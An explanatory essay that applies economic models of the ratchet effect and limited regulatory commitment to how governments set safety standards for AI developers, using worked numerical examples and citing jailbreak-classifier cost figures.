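# The ratchet effect and information asymmetry in setting safety standards for AI developers

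## How safety standards are set when the developer knows more than the regulator

The ratchet effect is the tendency of a firm to hold back or hide good performance when it expects a regulator to respond with a stricter standard. Economists have described it in planned economies, where a factory that beats this year's target gets a higher one next year, and in electric utilities, which often stop benefiting from cost savings once the regulator takes them into account. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) repeats a story about garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories so as not to look too productive. The effect arises only when the firm knows something the regulator does not and the regulator cannot commit to ignoring what it learns. Governments have begun to write safety standards for the companies that build advanced AI, and those companies know a good deal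 that governments do not.

One recent safeguard shows where the incentive could matter. People who want an AI model's help with, say, a chemical weapon write "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past the model's refusals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defends against them with classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it also required 23.7% more computation and made Claude refuse slightly more harmless questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that these two burdens limited how practical the system was to deploy. The new version checks all traffic using computations the model has already done, which adds very little work, and passes only suspicious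 exchanges to a classifier that needs more computation. The extra computation fell to about 1%, and wrongful refusals fell by 87%.

If a filter like this adds almost a quarter to computing costs, a regulator might require it only for the most dangerous models, but at 1% there is little reason not to require it of every developer. European rules already leave room for that step. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" and that a more efficient safeguard merits "consideration for wider adoption".

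A developer that announces a cheap safeguard may turn a voluntary measure into a requirement, and so lose the freedom to switch the filter off when customers complain. The announcement also suggests to the regulator that the company is good at making safety cheap and could probably meet a stricter requirement next time. Anthropic published anyway, perhaps because it wanted the credit or judged the regulatory risk small. A developer that chose not to publish would have left no announcement, which is one reason the ratchet effect is hard to study from published cases.

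### Set, observe, revise

Regulators usually set a standard, watch what firms do under it, and then revise it. Ambec and Coria (2021), in *The informational value of environmental taxes*, model this cycle in pollution control. In each period, the regulator sets a minimum level of clean-up, the firm decides whether to exceed it, and the regulator uses the firm's choice to set the next minimum. They find signs of the cycle in Sweden, where local authorities negotiate limits on nitrogen oxide emissions and a national tax gives many plants a reason to emit less than their limits allow. Plants that pay the tax have had their limits revised more often, and more strictly, than exempt plants.

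AI regulators observe developers through the developers' reports, test results and accounts of accidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that policymakers who receive timely information from developers will be able to write standards that respond better to where the technology is going. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European chapter recommended that the European Commission review the text regularly, for example every two years. They also assumed that the strictest obligations would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few firms, one firm's disclosure can change a regulator's overall view of what is feasible.

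All of this is sensible regulation. The difficulty is that the firm can see the revision coming.

In economics, *private information* means facts relevant to the standard that the developer knows and the regulator does not. The developer's *type* is the fixed private fact that the regulator most wants to learn, such as how much safeguards cost that developer. *Distortion* is the gap between the standard the regulator sets and the one it would set if it knew the developer's type.

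Here is a made-up example that uses the rule in Ambec and Coria's model. Suppose each unit of safeguards is worth 12 to the public and $q$ units cost the developer $\theta q^2/2$, where the developer's type, $\theta$, is 1 if its safeguards are cheap and 3 if they are expensive. A regulator who knew $\theta$ would add safeguards until the last unit cost as much as it was worth, where $\theta q = 12$. It would require 12 units from the cheap type and 4 from the expensive type. A regulator who thinks the two types are equally likely uses the average, $\theta = 2$, and requires 6 units from either.

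The standard is then 6 units too lax for the cheap type and 2 units too strict for the expensive type. The first error reduces the net benefit (the public's benefit minus the firm's cost) by 18, and the second reduces it by 6. The expensive type would want to prove its type. The cheap type spends 18 on safeguards, whereas a fully informed regulator would have made it spend 72. The 54 it saves is its *information rent*, the gain it keeps because the regulator does not know its type.

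Whether the firm keeps that rent depends on what its behaviour reveals to the regulator. If a developer with cheap safeguards goes well beyond the minimum and one with expensive safeguards does not, the regulator can tell them apart, which economists call *separation*. If both do exactly what the rule requires, the regulator learns nothing, which is called *pooling*. A firm can hold back only if it has some immediate reason to exceed the minimum. In Sweden the tax supplies that reason. For an AI developer it might be customers who want a safer product, or fear of a lawsuit. The ratchet effect appears when the firm gives up the immediate benefit of exceeding the minimum to keep the next period's standard low.

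The ratchet effect would matter little if the regulator could credibly promise to leave the standard alone after seeing what a developer can do. *Limited commitment* is the regulator's inability to bind itself, or its successors, to a future standard or to ignoring what it learns. Laffont and Tirole's simplest justification for assuming it is political, since the current administration cannot bind future ones. They add that new technologies can be costly or impossible to describe in advance, so someone has to keep discretion over how to treat them, and whoever has that discretion can use it against the firm. If the regulator in their model can commit, its best policy is to offer the same terms in both periods, and the ratcheting disappears. Such a promise would be hard to keep in AI. A minister who knew of a 1% safeguard against help with chemical weapons, and declined to require it because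 a predecessor had promised not to, would struggle to defend that decision in parliament. *Consumer Standards as a Strategic Device to Mitigate Ratchet Effects* ranks the ratchet effects that come from this lack of commitment among the major practical problems in regulating firms over time.

Hidden facts about a firm are also distinct from hidden effort. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the cost of a project equals the firm's built-in inefficiency minus the effort its manager puts in. The regulator sees the cost but not the inefficiency or the effort, so a high cost could mean an inefficient firm trying hard or an efficient firm making little effort. Similarly, a mediocre score on a jailbreak test could come from a developer for whom robust filters are expensive, or from one that could have done much better but assigned only two people to the work. The ratchet effect is driven by the firm's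 private knowledge of its built-in efficiency. An efficient firm can hide that efficiency by reducing its effort, because it then looks just like an inefficient firm.

A developer can also choose not to look for cheaper ways to comply. Puller (2006) points out that a regulator who cannot commit to a standard will be tempted to tighten it after a firm finds a cheaper way to meet it, which takes away the firm's gains from the discovery. A firm that foresees this has less reason to look. A cheap classifier might then never be developed, which is worse for safety than one that a developer keeps secret.

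### Hidden cheapness, hidden danger and rules that only tighten

The word "ratchet" gets attached to several different worries about regulation, and they have different causes.

The ratchet effect, strictly defined, occurs when a firm hides that safety is cheap. The public would welcome this information, but the firm expects the regulator to respond to it by setting a stricter standard, which would raise the firm's costs.

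*Hiding that a system is dangerous* follows the same logic. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them have published a safety framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. These frameworks typically use capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that promises tighter security and real-time monitoring if a model turns out to give novices meaningful help in making weapons of mass destruction.

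If crossing a threshold brings expensive obligations, a developer has a reason to avoid finding out that its model has crossed it. The developer could test less rigorously or delay testing. In 2025, however, several developers said they could not rule out that new models had reached a threshold, and they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. They were following policies they had written themselves, so their actions are weaker evidence of what they would do under rules written by a regulator.

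A safety standard will be too lax if the developer hides either how dangerous its system is or how cheap a safeguard would be. An accident may eventually expose the danger, but no accident will reveal that a safeguard would have cost 1%. That comes out only when somebody builds the safeguard or admits to having built it. Hidden danger is still the more urgent problem, because it can cause harm before anyone revises the standard.

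The *one-way ratchet* is a different effect, in which rules are easier to tighten or add than to loosen or remove, whatever firms reveal or conceal. Lee (2019), in *The Regulatory Ratchet*, attributes this to politics. The people who bear a rule's costs are scattered and seldom know what it costs them, while those who benefit organise to defend it, and the new problems it causes prompt calls for further rules. *Does Regulation Always Tighten?*, a post on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, accepts this logic but disputes that it fits the facts, because special interests often weaken rules.

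Separately, the two ratchets push standards in opposite directions. Standards end up too weak when firms hide what they can do, and too burdensome when rules accumulate and are never loosened. But the ratchets can also reinforce each other, because a developer that expects every tightening to be permanent has more to lose by showing that it could meet a stricter standard.

### The argument for lasting distortion

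Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask how regulation should adapt as the capabilities of AI agents evolve, and suggest that economists bring the incentive theory of regulation to the question. Applied to developers, that theory yields an argument with four premises:

1. Developers know things that the standard should depend on, and regulators do not know them.
2. Regulators cannot bind themselves to ignore what they learn.
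3. Developers gain more from a laxer future standard than from showing what they know.
4. Nothing else brings the information out in time.

Therefore safety standards for AI stay distorted, at a cost to safety.

The first premise is that the developer knows safety-relevant facts that the regulator doesn't, such as how dangerous a model is, how well its safeguards work and how much better ones would cost. Most ordinary commercial secrets would not change a safety rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for emerging risks and how effective their protections are. It also notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. Regulators have partly worked around their ignorance by choosing something easier to measure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*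 (2026) observes that developers' own frameworks refer to capability, while regulators have relied on the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for it.

Much of the disagreement about the second premise will be about what counts as binding. A regulator's promise can be imperfect as long as developers believe it will hold over the period they plan for. If AI companies plan a year or two ahead, a fixed interval between revisions might provide some of that assurance.

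The third premise is that a developer usually values being left alone more than what it could gain from a safer product or a stricter standard. A safer product may sell better. A firm with a cost advantage may even want a strict standard because its competitors would find it harder to meet, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Puller weighs this incentive against the fear of a tighter rule.

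The fourth premise can hold even though information leaves a company in many ways besides its own announcements, including through inspectors, outside testers, employees who talk, rivals who publish the same discovery, and accidents. These channels only have to be too slow. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. A fact about last year's model that reaches the regulator today may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

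The conclusion also contains two claims, and the argument fully succeeds only if both are true. The error in the standards has to persist, and it has to leave safeguards weaker than an informed regulator would have required. Standards might stay distorted without much harm to safety if the error is small or falls mainly on firms that the regulator treats too strictly. They might also be badly wrong for a year and then recover.

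## The ratchet effect: why a firm hides what it can do

Economists first studied the ratchet effect in Soviet factories. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, a manager who met the output target in the annual plan earned a bonus worth 40 to 60% of a month's salary, and a manager who beat the target earned more. But planners based new targets on past output, a practice called "planning from the achieved level", so they raised the target after a good year without a matching increase in resources. A manager whose factory could have made 120 units against a target of 100 had good reason to stop at 103.

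Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager's choice as a trade-off between a larger reward now and more ambitious targets later. The planner in this model uses a given rule to set future targets from current performance.

A made-up rule shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a manager earns 10 roubles for each unit above target, and every year the planner moves the target halfway towards what the factory has just produced. One extra unit earns the manager 10 roubles now, but it raises next year's target by half a unit and the following year's by a quarter, so the manager loses 5 roubles, then 2.50, then 1.25, and so on. These losses add up to 10 roubles, so a manager who cares about later years as much as this one gains nothing from the extra unit. One who values each year at 90% of the year before gains about 1.80 roubles.

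The Soviet case is useful as a source of the ratchet idea but weaker as evidence for it, because economists have disputed whether planners and managers behaved this way. In 1980 David Granick argued from statistics that Soviet planners did not raise targets in response to performance. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replies with East German data, in which planners adjusted targets after the fact, partly in response to performance, and argues that Granick's own Soviet sources point the same way. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, take the ratchet as given but challenge the conventional view that managers respond by producing less than they could.

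### A planner who draws conclusions

In Weitzman's model, the planner sticks to a rule for revising targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, objected that real planners seldom commit to any such procedure. Firms may not believe a promise to follow one, and a new planner may feel no duty to honour it. Writing long-term plans for many firms is also expensive, and the planner may later learn things about a firm that ought to change the plan.

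Their planner therefore observes the factory's output, infers how productive the factory is, and sets the best terms given that belief. The manager anticipates that the planner will do this.

The factory in their model has either low or high productivity. In the second period, the planner never pays a low-productivity factory more than it needs to keep running, so that factory has no later gain to protect and chooses whatever output pays best in the first period. A high-productivity factory can do the same, or it can copy the output of a less productive one. Copying reduces its first-period bonus but leaves the planner unsure about its productivity, so the planner has to offer more generous terms in the second period.

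What happens depends on how the cost of concealment compares with the discounted value of those later terms:

- If concealment is cheap, all productive factories hide, and the planner learns nothing.
- If concealment is expensive enough, all of them reveal themselves.
- In between, some hide and some reveal, in the proportion that makes each factory indifferent between the two.

The planner can counter this by raising the first-period bonus, so that the manager gives up more by hiding. In the published version, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) stress that this bonus can exceed the best one for a single period, because the planner is in effect paying for information. A harsher method is to set terms so demanding that only a productive factory can operate, which reveals whether the factory is productive. Freixas and colleagues find that this can be the planner's best policy over two periods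 even when the planner would want both kinds of factory running in a single one. A very strict AI safety standard could reveal developers' costs in the same way, but it would drive out those who find safety expensive.

The logic isn't confined to planning. Freixas and colleagues mention the efficient typist who is soon overloaded with work, and carmakers facing emissions controls.

### The 1988 model

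Laffont and Tirole replaced the two productivity levels with a continuous range and added hidden effort. In each of two periods, the firm carries out a project that costs

$$c_t = \beta - e_t$$

Here $\beta$ is the firm's type, meaning its built-in inefficiency, and is the same in both periods. The manager's effort to cut costs in period $t$ is $e_t$. The manager knows both $\beta$ and $e_t$, but the regulator sees only the cost and starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of $\beta$.

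The regulator reimburses the cost and adds a payment $w$. Effort causes the manager a disutility $\psi(e)$, which rises ever faster with effort, so the manager's gain in each period is $w - \psi(e)$. Because taxes distort the economy, the regulator has a reason not to pay more than necessary.

A regulator who knew $\beta$ would ask for effort up to the point where one more unit causes as much disutility as it saves in cost. That level, $e^*$, satisfies $\psi'(e^*) = 1$. The regulator would pay the manager exactly $\psi(e^*)$, and the manager would gain nothing.

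Now suppose the regulator does not know $\beta$ and there is only one period. An efficient firm can match the cost of a less efficient firm with less effort, and it keeps the difference as its information rent. The effort it saves always equals the gap between the two types, but the rent grows with the effort the regulator demands from inefficient firms, because the same saving spares the manager more disutility when effort is high. To reduce the rent, the regulator asks for less than $e^*$ from every type except the most efficient. Under a mild condition on the distribution of types, this scheme still achieves full separation, meaning that each type chooses a different cost and the regulator could infer $\beta$ at the end.

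With a second period, that becomes a problem for the firm. The regulator and the firm have only short-term contracts. The regulator announces how first-period payment will depend on cost, and the firm chooses its effort. After observing the cost, the regulator updates its beliefs and offers the second-period terms that are best given those beliefs. The firm can accept them or quit and receive nothing.

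### Why no scheme separates every type

Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period scheme, however clever, leads every type to choose a different cost.

If one did, the regulator would know $\beta$ after the first period and would hold the firm to zero gain in the second. The firm would therefore choose the cost that maximises its first-period gain alone.

But the firm can gain by copying one that is very slightly less efficient, of type $\beta + \varepsilon$. The firm's first-period payoff curve is almost flat near its maximum, so a small step away from it loses an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. In the second period, the regulator believes it faces type $\beta + \varepsilon$, so it sets a cost target of $\beta + \varepsilon - e^*$ and pays $\psi(e^*)$. The real firm reaches that target with effort $e^* - \varepsilon$ and keeps roughly $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, this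 gain (first-order in $\varepsilon$) is much bigger than the first-period loss (second-order).

For example, suppose $\psi(e) = e^2/2$, so that $e^* = 1$, and the first-period contract lets the firm keep every unit of cost it saves. A firm that exaggerates its inefficiency by 0.1 loses 0.005 in the first period and gains 0.095 in the second, which is 19 times the loss. If it exaggerates by only 0.01, it loses 0.00005 and gains 0.00995, which is 199 times the loss.

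A regulator could pay firms enough extra in the first period for revealing that they are efficient to make up for the rent they lose later, but this would also attract slightly less efficient firms. Such a firm could copy a more efficient one, collect the extra pay, and quit before the second period, when the regulator would set a cost target it could meet only at a loss. Baron (1991), in *Information, Incentives, and Commitment in Regulatory Mechanisms*, works through the same strategy for a regulated telephone company.

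The formal proof derives a contradiction from these two temptations. Let $g(x)$ be the first-period gain, including pay, of a firm of type $\beta$ if it behaves as type $x$ would. Let $d$ be the discount factor, the weight the firm puts on the second period.

- The firm must not want to copy a slightly more efficient type and then quit. This requires $g'(\beta) \geq 0$.
- It must not want to copy a slightly less efficient type and collect the later rent. This requires $g'(\beta) + d \leq 0$.

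Both conditions cannot hold if $d$ is positive, that is, if the firm cares about the second period at all. (Laffont and Tirole first show that under full separation cost must rise with inefficiency, which guarantees that these slopes exist for almost every type.)

#### How much the regulator can still learn

The result rules out full separation, but the regulator may still learn which band of types a firm belongs to, with every type in a band choosing the same cost. When the disutility of effort is quadratic, Laffont and Tirole show that the costs chosen by different bands must lie at least $d e^*$ apart, where $d$ is the firm's discount factor and $e^*$ is the whole cost reduction that an informed regulator would obtain through effort. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gaps are at least 90% of that reduction, so the regulator can learn the firm's type only very roughly.

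The paper's other main result covers a regulator who is already fairly sure of $\beta$. If the range of possible types is narrow enough, the regulator can do better than full pooling only through an equilibrium in which almost all types choose the same cost, or through a complicated one in which types far apart still pool. The welfare lost through pooling also shrinks towards zero as the range narrows, so the case for accepting pooling is strongest when the range is narrow. The fall in the cost of Anthropic's classifiers suggests that the range for AI safeguards can be wide. For a wide range, Laffont and Tirole show that full separation is impossible, but they don't show that the regulator should settle for pooling.

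Pooling can misallocate effort without reducing the total. Laffont and Tirole work out the best pooled target for a narrow range of equally likely types with quadratic disutility, and find that average first-period effort is the same as it would be if the regulator could commit. But efficient firms make too little effort, while inefficient ones work harder than an informed regulator would ask them to.

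This is consistent with the earlier model, in which productive factories sometimes reveal themselves, because with only two types a factory can't tell the small lies that defeat the regulator. Laffont and Tirole find that separation can be feasible with a finite number of types, but as the types become more numerous and closer together, it requires increasingly extreme costs, which the regulator would not want.

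### What a binding promise would change

An earlier working paper by Laffont and Tirole shows why a regulator who could commit would offer the one-period scheme twice. Suppose a plan assigns a firm one cost and payment in the first period and a different pair in the second. Apart from scale, the firm and the regulator would value this plan the same as a one-period lottery that gives the first pair with probability $1/(1+d)$ and the second with probability $d/(1+d)$. But each additional unit of effort is more unpleasant than the last, so a steady, average level of effort is better than a gamble between high and low. The best plan therefore has the same terms in both periods, and those are the terms of the one-period scheme.

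The regulator would still learn $\beta$ at the end of the first period. It would simply have promised to do nothing about it.

Baron's telephone example shows how uncomfortable that promise could be to keep. The firm knows its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, and the regulator does not. A lower price means more output, which increases the rent of low-cost firms, so the regulator's best policy is to set prices above marginal cost. If it considers every cost from zero up to some maximum equally likely, the best price is twice marginal cost. Under the distribution Baron uses to make high costs more likely, the best price is 50% above marginal cost. Once the firm has picked its price from the menu, the regulator knows its cost and can see that customers are overpaying, but must leave the overcharge in place to keep its promise. Baron quotes the economists Paul Joskow and Richard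 Schmalensee, who called such a policy "plainly irresponsible even if it were credible".

The promise is worth making because the firm's private information stays the same in every period. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship*, study a regulator that can commit while the firm's costs change over time. They find that the best policy depends on how much one period's costs reveal about later ones. If the costs are unrelated, the firm initially knows no more than the regulator about its later costs, and Baron notes that the regulator can set price equal to marginal cost from the second period on.

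#### The fairness arrangement

Full commitment is hard for a government. *Commitment and Fairness in a Dynamic Regulatory Relationship* (Baron and Besanko, 1987) proposes a weaker bargain. The firm agrees not to quit as long as the regulator's terms would let a firm of the type it revealed earlier avoid a loss. The regulator can still use everything it learns.

This stops a firm from taking the money and quitting. An inefficient firm that imitated an efficient one would have to stay for the second period on terms that are "fair" only to the efficient firm, so it would lose money. The regulator can now pay efficient firms to reveal their efficiency without attracting imitators, which makes separation possible.

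The ratchet effect remains, though. An efficient firm that reveals its low cost loses its later rent, so the regulator has to compensate it in advance. Baron reports that these first-period payments have to be larger than under full commitment and that welfare is lower as a result. The regulator may do better with coarse terms, which set the same price for firms with quite different costs. With a single price cap in the first period, for example, the firm makes no choice that would reveal its cost, so the regulator learns nothing new to exploit in the second. Baron and Besanko nonetheless give an example in which both the firm and the regulator prefer fairness to a policy that is feasible without any commitment.

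Accounting rules can have a similar effect. If the regulator must let a firm recover a large past investment over several years, a firm that leaves before then loses the remaining payments. Baron shows that this loss can be enough to keep the firm from leaving, although the effect is weaker if the firm financed the investment with debt it could default on.

Baron also considers investment that lowers future costs. If the regulator cannot see the investment but will learn the firm's costs and remove all its later profit, the firm has no reason to invest beyond what it can recover in the first period. This is close to Puller's worry that firms will stop looking for cheaper ways to comply. It gives the regulator another reason to prefer coarse terms, because a regulator that does not learn the firm's exact costs cannot take away everything the firm gains by reducing them.

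### A standard without payments

AI safety regulators rarely have a contract with the developer or money to pay it. They set a standard, and the developer bears the cost. A made-up example shows how the ratchet effect works in that setting.

Suppose a standard of stringency $s$ brings the public a benefit of $10s - s^2/2$. Meeting it costs the developer $2s$ if its safeguards are cheap and $6s$ if they are expensive, and the regulator considers these equally likely. One more unit of stringency is worth $10 - s$ to the public, so an informed regulator would set a standard of 8 for a low-cost developer and 4 for a high-cost one. An uninformed regulator uses the average cost of 4 per unit and sets a standard of 6.

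For one period before setting the standard, the regulator watches what developers do voluntarily. A low-cost developer can show good performance, perhaps by releasing a model with a much better filter than the law requires, and gains $R$ through customers, reputation or a lower risk of lawsuits. A high-cost developer cannot match that performance. In the second period, which developers weight by $d$, the regulator sets each developer's standard according to what it believes about that developer.

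A low-cost developer that shows good performance will face a standard of 8, which costs it 16. Its savings from hiding depend on what the regulator infers from ordinary performance, and therefore on what other low-cost developers do.

If all low-cost developers hide what they can do, the regulator learns nothing from ordinary performance. The standard is then 6, which costs a low-cost developer 12, so hiding saves it 4. All low-cost developers hide if $R$ is below $4d$.

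If all low-cost developers reveal their costs, the regulator takes ordinary performance as proof of high costs and sets a standard of 4. A low-cost developer that hid its costs would then pay 8 instead of 16, so it is stable for all of them to reveal only if $R$ is at least $8d$.

Between those values, a fraction $h$ of low-cost developers hide. The regulator works out the chance that a developer with ordinary performance is really low-cost, which is $h/(1+h)$, and sets a standard of $4 + 4h/(1+h)$. Hiding then saves $8/(1+h)$ in the second period. For developers to be indifferent, this saving, discounted, must equal $R$, which gives

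$$h = \frac{8d}{R} - 1$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $R = 5$, 44% of low-cost developers hide, and every developer with ordinary performance faces a standard of about 5.2. Hiding becomes more rewarding as more developers reveal, because the regulator becomes more inclined to believe that the others have high costs.

When all low-cost developers hide, the second period looks like this:

| | Low-cost developer | High-cost developer |
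|---|---|---|
| Standard if the regulator is informed | 8 | 4 |
| Net benefit if the regulator is informed | 32 | 8 |
| Standard under pooling | 6 | 6 |
| Net benefit under pooling | 30 | 6 |

Pooling loses 2 units of welfare whichever type the developer is, because the standard is too lax for the low-cost developer and too strict for the high-cost one. The low-cost developer earns an information rent of 4, because it pays 12 instead of the 16 an informed regulator would have made it pay.

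#### Where the harm to safety comes from

The average standard is 6 whether or not the regulator is informed. Under pooling, the public's average safety benefit rises from 40 to 42, while developers' average costs rise from 20 to 24. So in this example the ratchet effect raises costs by more than it raises benefits, but it doesn't make the average standard laxer.

When the developer actually has low costs, safety suffers and the public benefit falls from 48 to 42. This case may describe AI better than the average does, because developers' costs are probably correlated. A filter that is cheap for one developer may well be cheap for the others, and if they all hide how cheap it is, every standard is too lax at the same time.

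The loss of 2 also excludes losses in the first period. Suppose $R = 3$ and $d = 0.9$. A low-cost developer gives up 3 now to save 3.6 later. In the meantime, its customers and anyone else the better filter would have protected go without it. If that filter would have prevented serious misuse, withholding it could do more damage than the standard that followed.

### Which assumptions do the work

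The ratchet effect requires the developer's costs to persist from one period to the next. If the regulator could learn nothing about next year's costs from this year's performance, the developer would have no reason to hide its performance. Laffont and Tirole relax this assumption only slightly, by letting the developer's type change a little between periods, and find that full pooling still beats any scheme that separates every type. AI safeguards can change much more than that in a year, and a developer and its regulator may deal with each other over many more periods than the two in Laffont and Tirole's model.

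A developer hides what it can do only if it also values the future enough. Both thresholds in the example, $4d$ and $8d$, fall in proportion to $d$. A developer that expects its current safeguards to be obsolete before the next revision has little to gain by hiding what they can do.

The gain from showing good performance matters just as much. Laffont and Tirole compare their model with one by Bengt Holmström in which workers try to prove their ability. Neither side knows that ability at the start, and employers compete for workers who have performed well. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Charness, Kuhn and Villeval report a labour-market experiment in which competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect.

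The ratchet effect can arise even when a developer does not fully know its own costs at the start. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* treats the effect as a problem of hidden effort and learning, and still finds that no intermediate level of effort is achievable in the first period. This matters for AI because a developer may discover what a safeguard costs only by building it.

#### What changes when the regulator cannot pay

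If a regulator can make payments, it can use the standard to set the level of safety and the payments to decide who bears the cost. Otherwise, the standard determines both, so the regulator cannot require 8 units of safeguards from a developer and compensate it for admitting that they were cheap.

It can try to raise $R$, for example by giving safer developers an advantage in government contracts. This corresponds to the higher first-period bonus in the planning model. In the example, raising $R$ to $8d$ makes every low-cost developer reveal itself.

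Suppose $R = 2d$, so that without commitment every low-cost developer hides. A regulator that could commit could promise a standard of 6.5 to developers that show good performance and 5.5 to the rest. A low-cost developer would pay 2 more in the second period by revealing itself, which $R$ just covers. The welfare loss for each type would fall from 2 to about 1.1, and the public would get the better filter in the first period. But once a developer had revealed its low costs, the regulator would want to raise its standard from 6.5 to 8. If developers expect this, they hide, and the standard goes back to 6 for everyone.

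High-cost developers also have more to lose from being mistaken for low-cost ones when nobody compensates them. In the planning model, the unproductive factory makes no surplus in the second period whatever the planner believes, so it loses nothing if the planner thinks it is productive. In the example, a high-cost developer pays 36 under pooling and would pay only 24 if it could prove its costs, so it has a strong reason to open its books to an auditor. The example rules this out by assuming that the regulator learns only from performance.

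Finally, without payments, a developer has nothing to collect before it quits, and it may not want to leave a large market. Laffont and Tirole's proof depends on the firm being able to quit, so that it loses nothing if the regulator mistakes it for a more efficient one. They point out that full separation can occur in older signalling models, where that mistake harms the firm. Their impossibility result therefore does not apply directly to a developer that has to stay and meet whatever standard comes next.

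If such developers can instead choose exactly how well to perform, each might underperform by an amount that depends on its costs. A regulator that knows this could work out from each developer's performance what it can really do. The regulator could then set the correct standard, but developers would have held back their safeguards in the meantime.

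## Whether the distortion fades or lasts

Laffont and Tirole's proof covers two periods, so it doesn't show whether a regulator eventually learns what developers can do. A standard that is wrong in one period may still be corrected in a later one.

A fully informed regulator would set the standard $s^*(\theta)$ for a developer of type $\theta$, while the actual regulator sets $s_t$ in period $t$. The distortion fades if the gap between $s_t$ and $s^*(\theta)$ shrinks to zero over time. It persists if, for some type of developer, there is a lasting chance that the gap does not close. This usually happens because the regulator stops learning about the developer's type, so the standard remains a compromise between types. If the developer's costs change, the right standard changes too, and the distortion persists if the regulator never catches up.

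The distortion can fade even if the regulator does not learn everything. If the same standard suits two types of developer, confusing them does not harm safety.

### Learn nothing, or lose the high-cost type

Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, give the most pessimistic answer. They study a firm and a worker who can deal with each other indefinitely. Only the worker knows whether their cost of producing quality is low or high, and this cost never changes. In each period the firm offers a menu of contracts, each specifying a quality and a payment, and the worker accepts one or quits for good. The firm can commit only to the current period's terms.

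As both sides become very patient, only two outcomes remain. If the firm thinks a low-cost worker is unlikely, it offers terms in every period that are just good enough to keep a high-cost worker. Both types accept, so the firm never learns which type it has. If the firm thinks a low-cost worker is likely enough, it offers terms that only a low-cost worker would accept, and a high-cost worker leaves at the start.

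The previous section's example shows why, assuming that the regulator now pays for the safeguards and that stringency cannot go above 10. As before, each unit of stringency costs the developer either 2 or 6. The right standard is 8 if the unit cost is 2, with a net benefit of 32, and 4 if the unit cost is 6, with a net benefit of 8.

A developer that the regulator believes to be high-cost receives 24 each period for meeting a standard of 4. If its costs are actually low, it spends only 8 and keeps 16. Once it reveals its costs, the regulator pays only what the safeguards cost, and the developer loses that gain in every later period. To get the developer to reveal its costs, the regulator therefore has to offer it the discounted value of those future gains in advance, which is $16\delta/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is both sides' discount factor.

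A large payment in advance also attracts high-cost developers, who can take the money and quit. The regulator's best deterrent is to demand the maximum stringency of 10 in exchange for the payment, and to demand nothing that period from a developer that says its costs are high. Meeting a standard of 10 costs a high-cost developer 40 more than a low-cost one. Separation without exit is therefore possible only if

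$$\frac{16\delta}{1-\delta} \leq 40$$

which means that $\delta$ can be at most about 0.71. In Gerardi and Maestri's notation the limit is $1/(1+q_H^*)$, where $q_H^*$ is the efficient quality for the high-cost type as a fraction of the maximum, here 0.4. They also show that a very patient firm gains nothing from subtler schemes that extract the information a little at a time.

That leaves the regulator with two options. It can offer everyone the high-cost developer's terms, for a net benefit of 8, or it can insist on a standard of 8 and pay only 16, which yields 32 if the developer is low-cost and nothing if it is high-cost. The second option is better when the chance that the developer is low-cost is above 25%. A regulator that could commit would drive out high-cost developers only if that chance were above 50%. If the chance is one in three, a committed regulator would keep both types,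 with standards of 8 and 2, while a patient regulator that could not commit would lose the high-cost one.

Below 25%, the standard stays at 4 forever, which is right for a high-cost developer but half what it should be for a low-cost one.

#### What dismissal would mean for a regulator

A regulator can set a standard so strict that high-cost developers leave the market, although it cannot dismiss a company. Suppose developers pay for their own safeguards, as they usually do, and each earns 40 from selling a model before that expense. At a standard of 8, a low-cost developer spends 16 and stays. A high-cost developer would spend 48, so it leaves. The regulator now knows the costs of everyone who remains, but the public has lost the other developers' products, and the remaining developers have fewer competitors.

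An AI regulator has less reason to do this than the firm in the model. The firm drives out high-cost workers partly to stop overpaying low-cost ones, but a regulator that pays nobody has no such money to save. In the previous section's example without payments, moving a low-cost developer from the pooled standard of 6 to the correct standard of 8 raises the net benefit only from 30 to 32. For AI, the greater danger is probably that the regulator learns nothing.

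#### Two assumptions behind the pessimism

The result depends on patience. Gerardi and Maestri find that if $\delta$ is low enough (below 0.5 with the numbers used here), there is an equilibrium in which the firm learns the worker's type within a fixed number of periods, whatever it believed at the start. Even then, the firm may learn the type by driving out the high-cost type.

The result also depends on the worker being unable to return after quitting. If the worker can refuse every contract in one period and return in the next, patient parties can sustain almost any arrangement that benefits both of them, including one that gives the firm nearly everything it could have achieved with full commitment. A worker who has revealed low costs can refuse a stingy offer without ending the relationship, which protects some of the gain from being honest. A developer that holds a model back from one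 country for a year and then releases it there is in a similar position. But the theorem shows only that good arrangements are possible, along with many worse ones.

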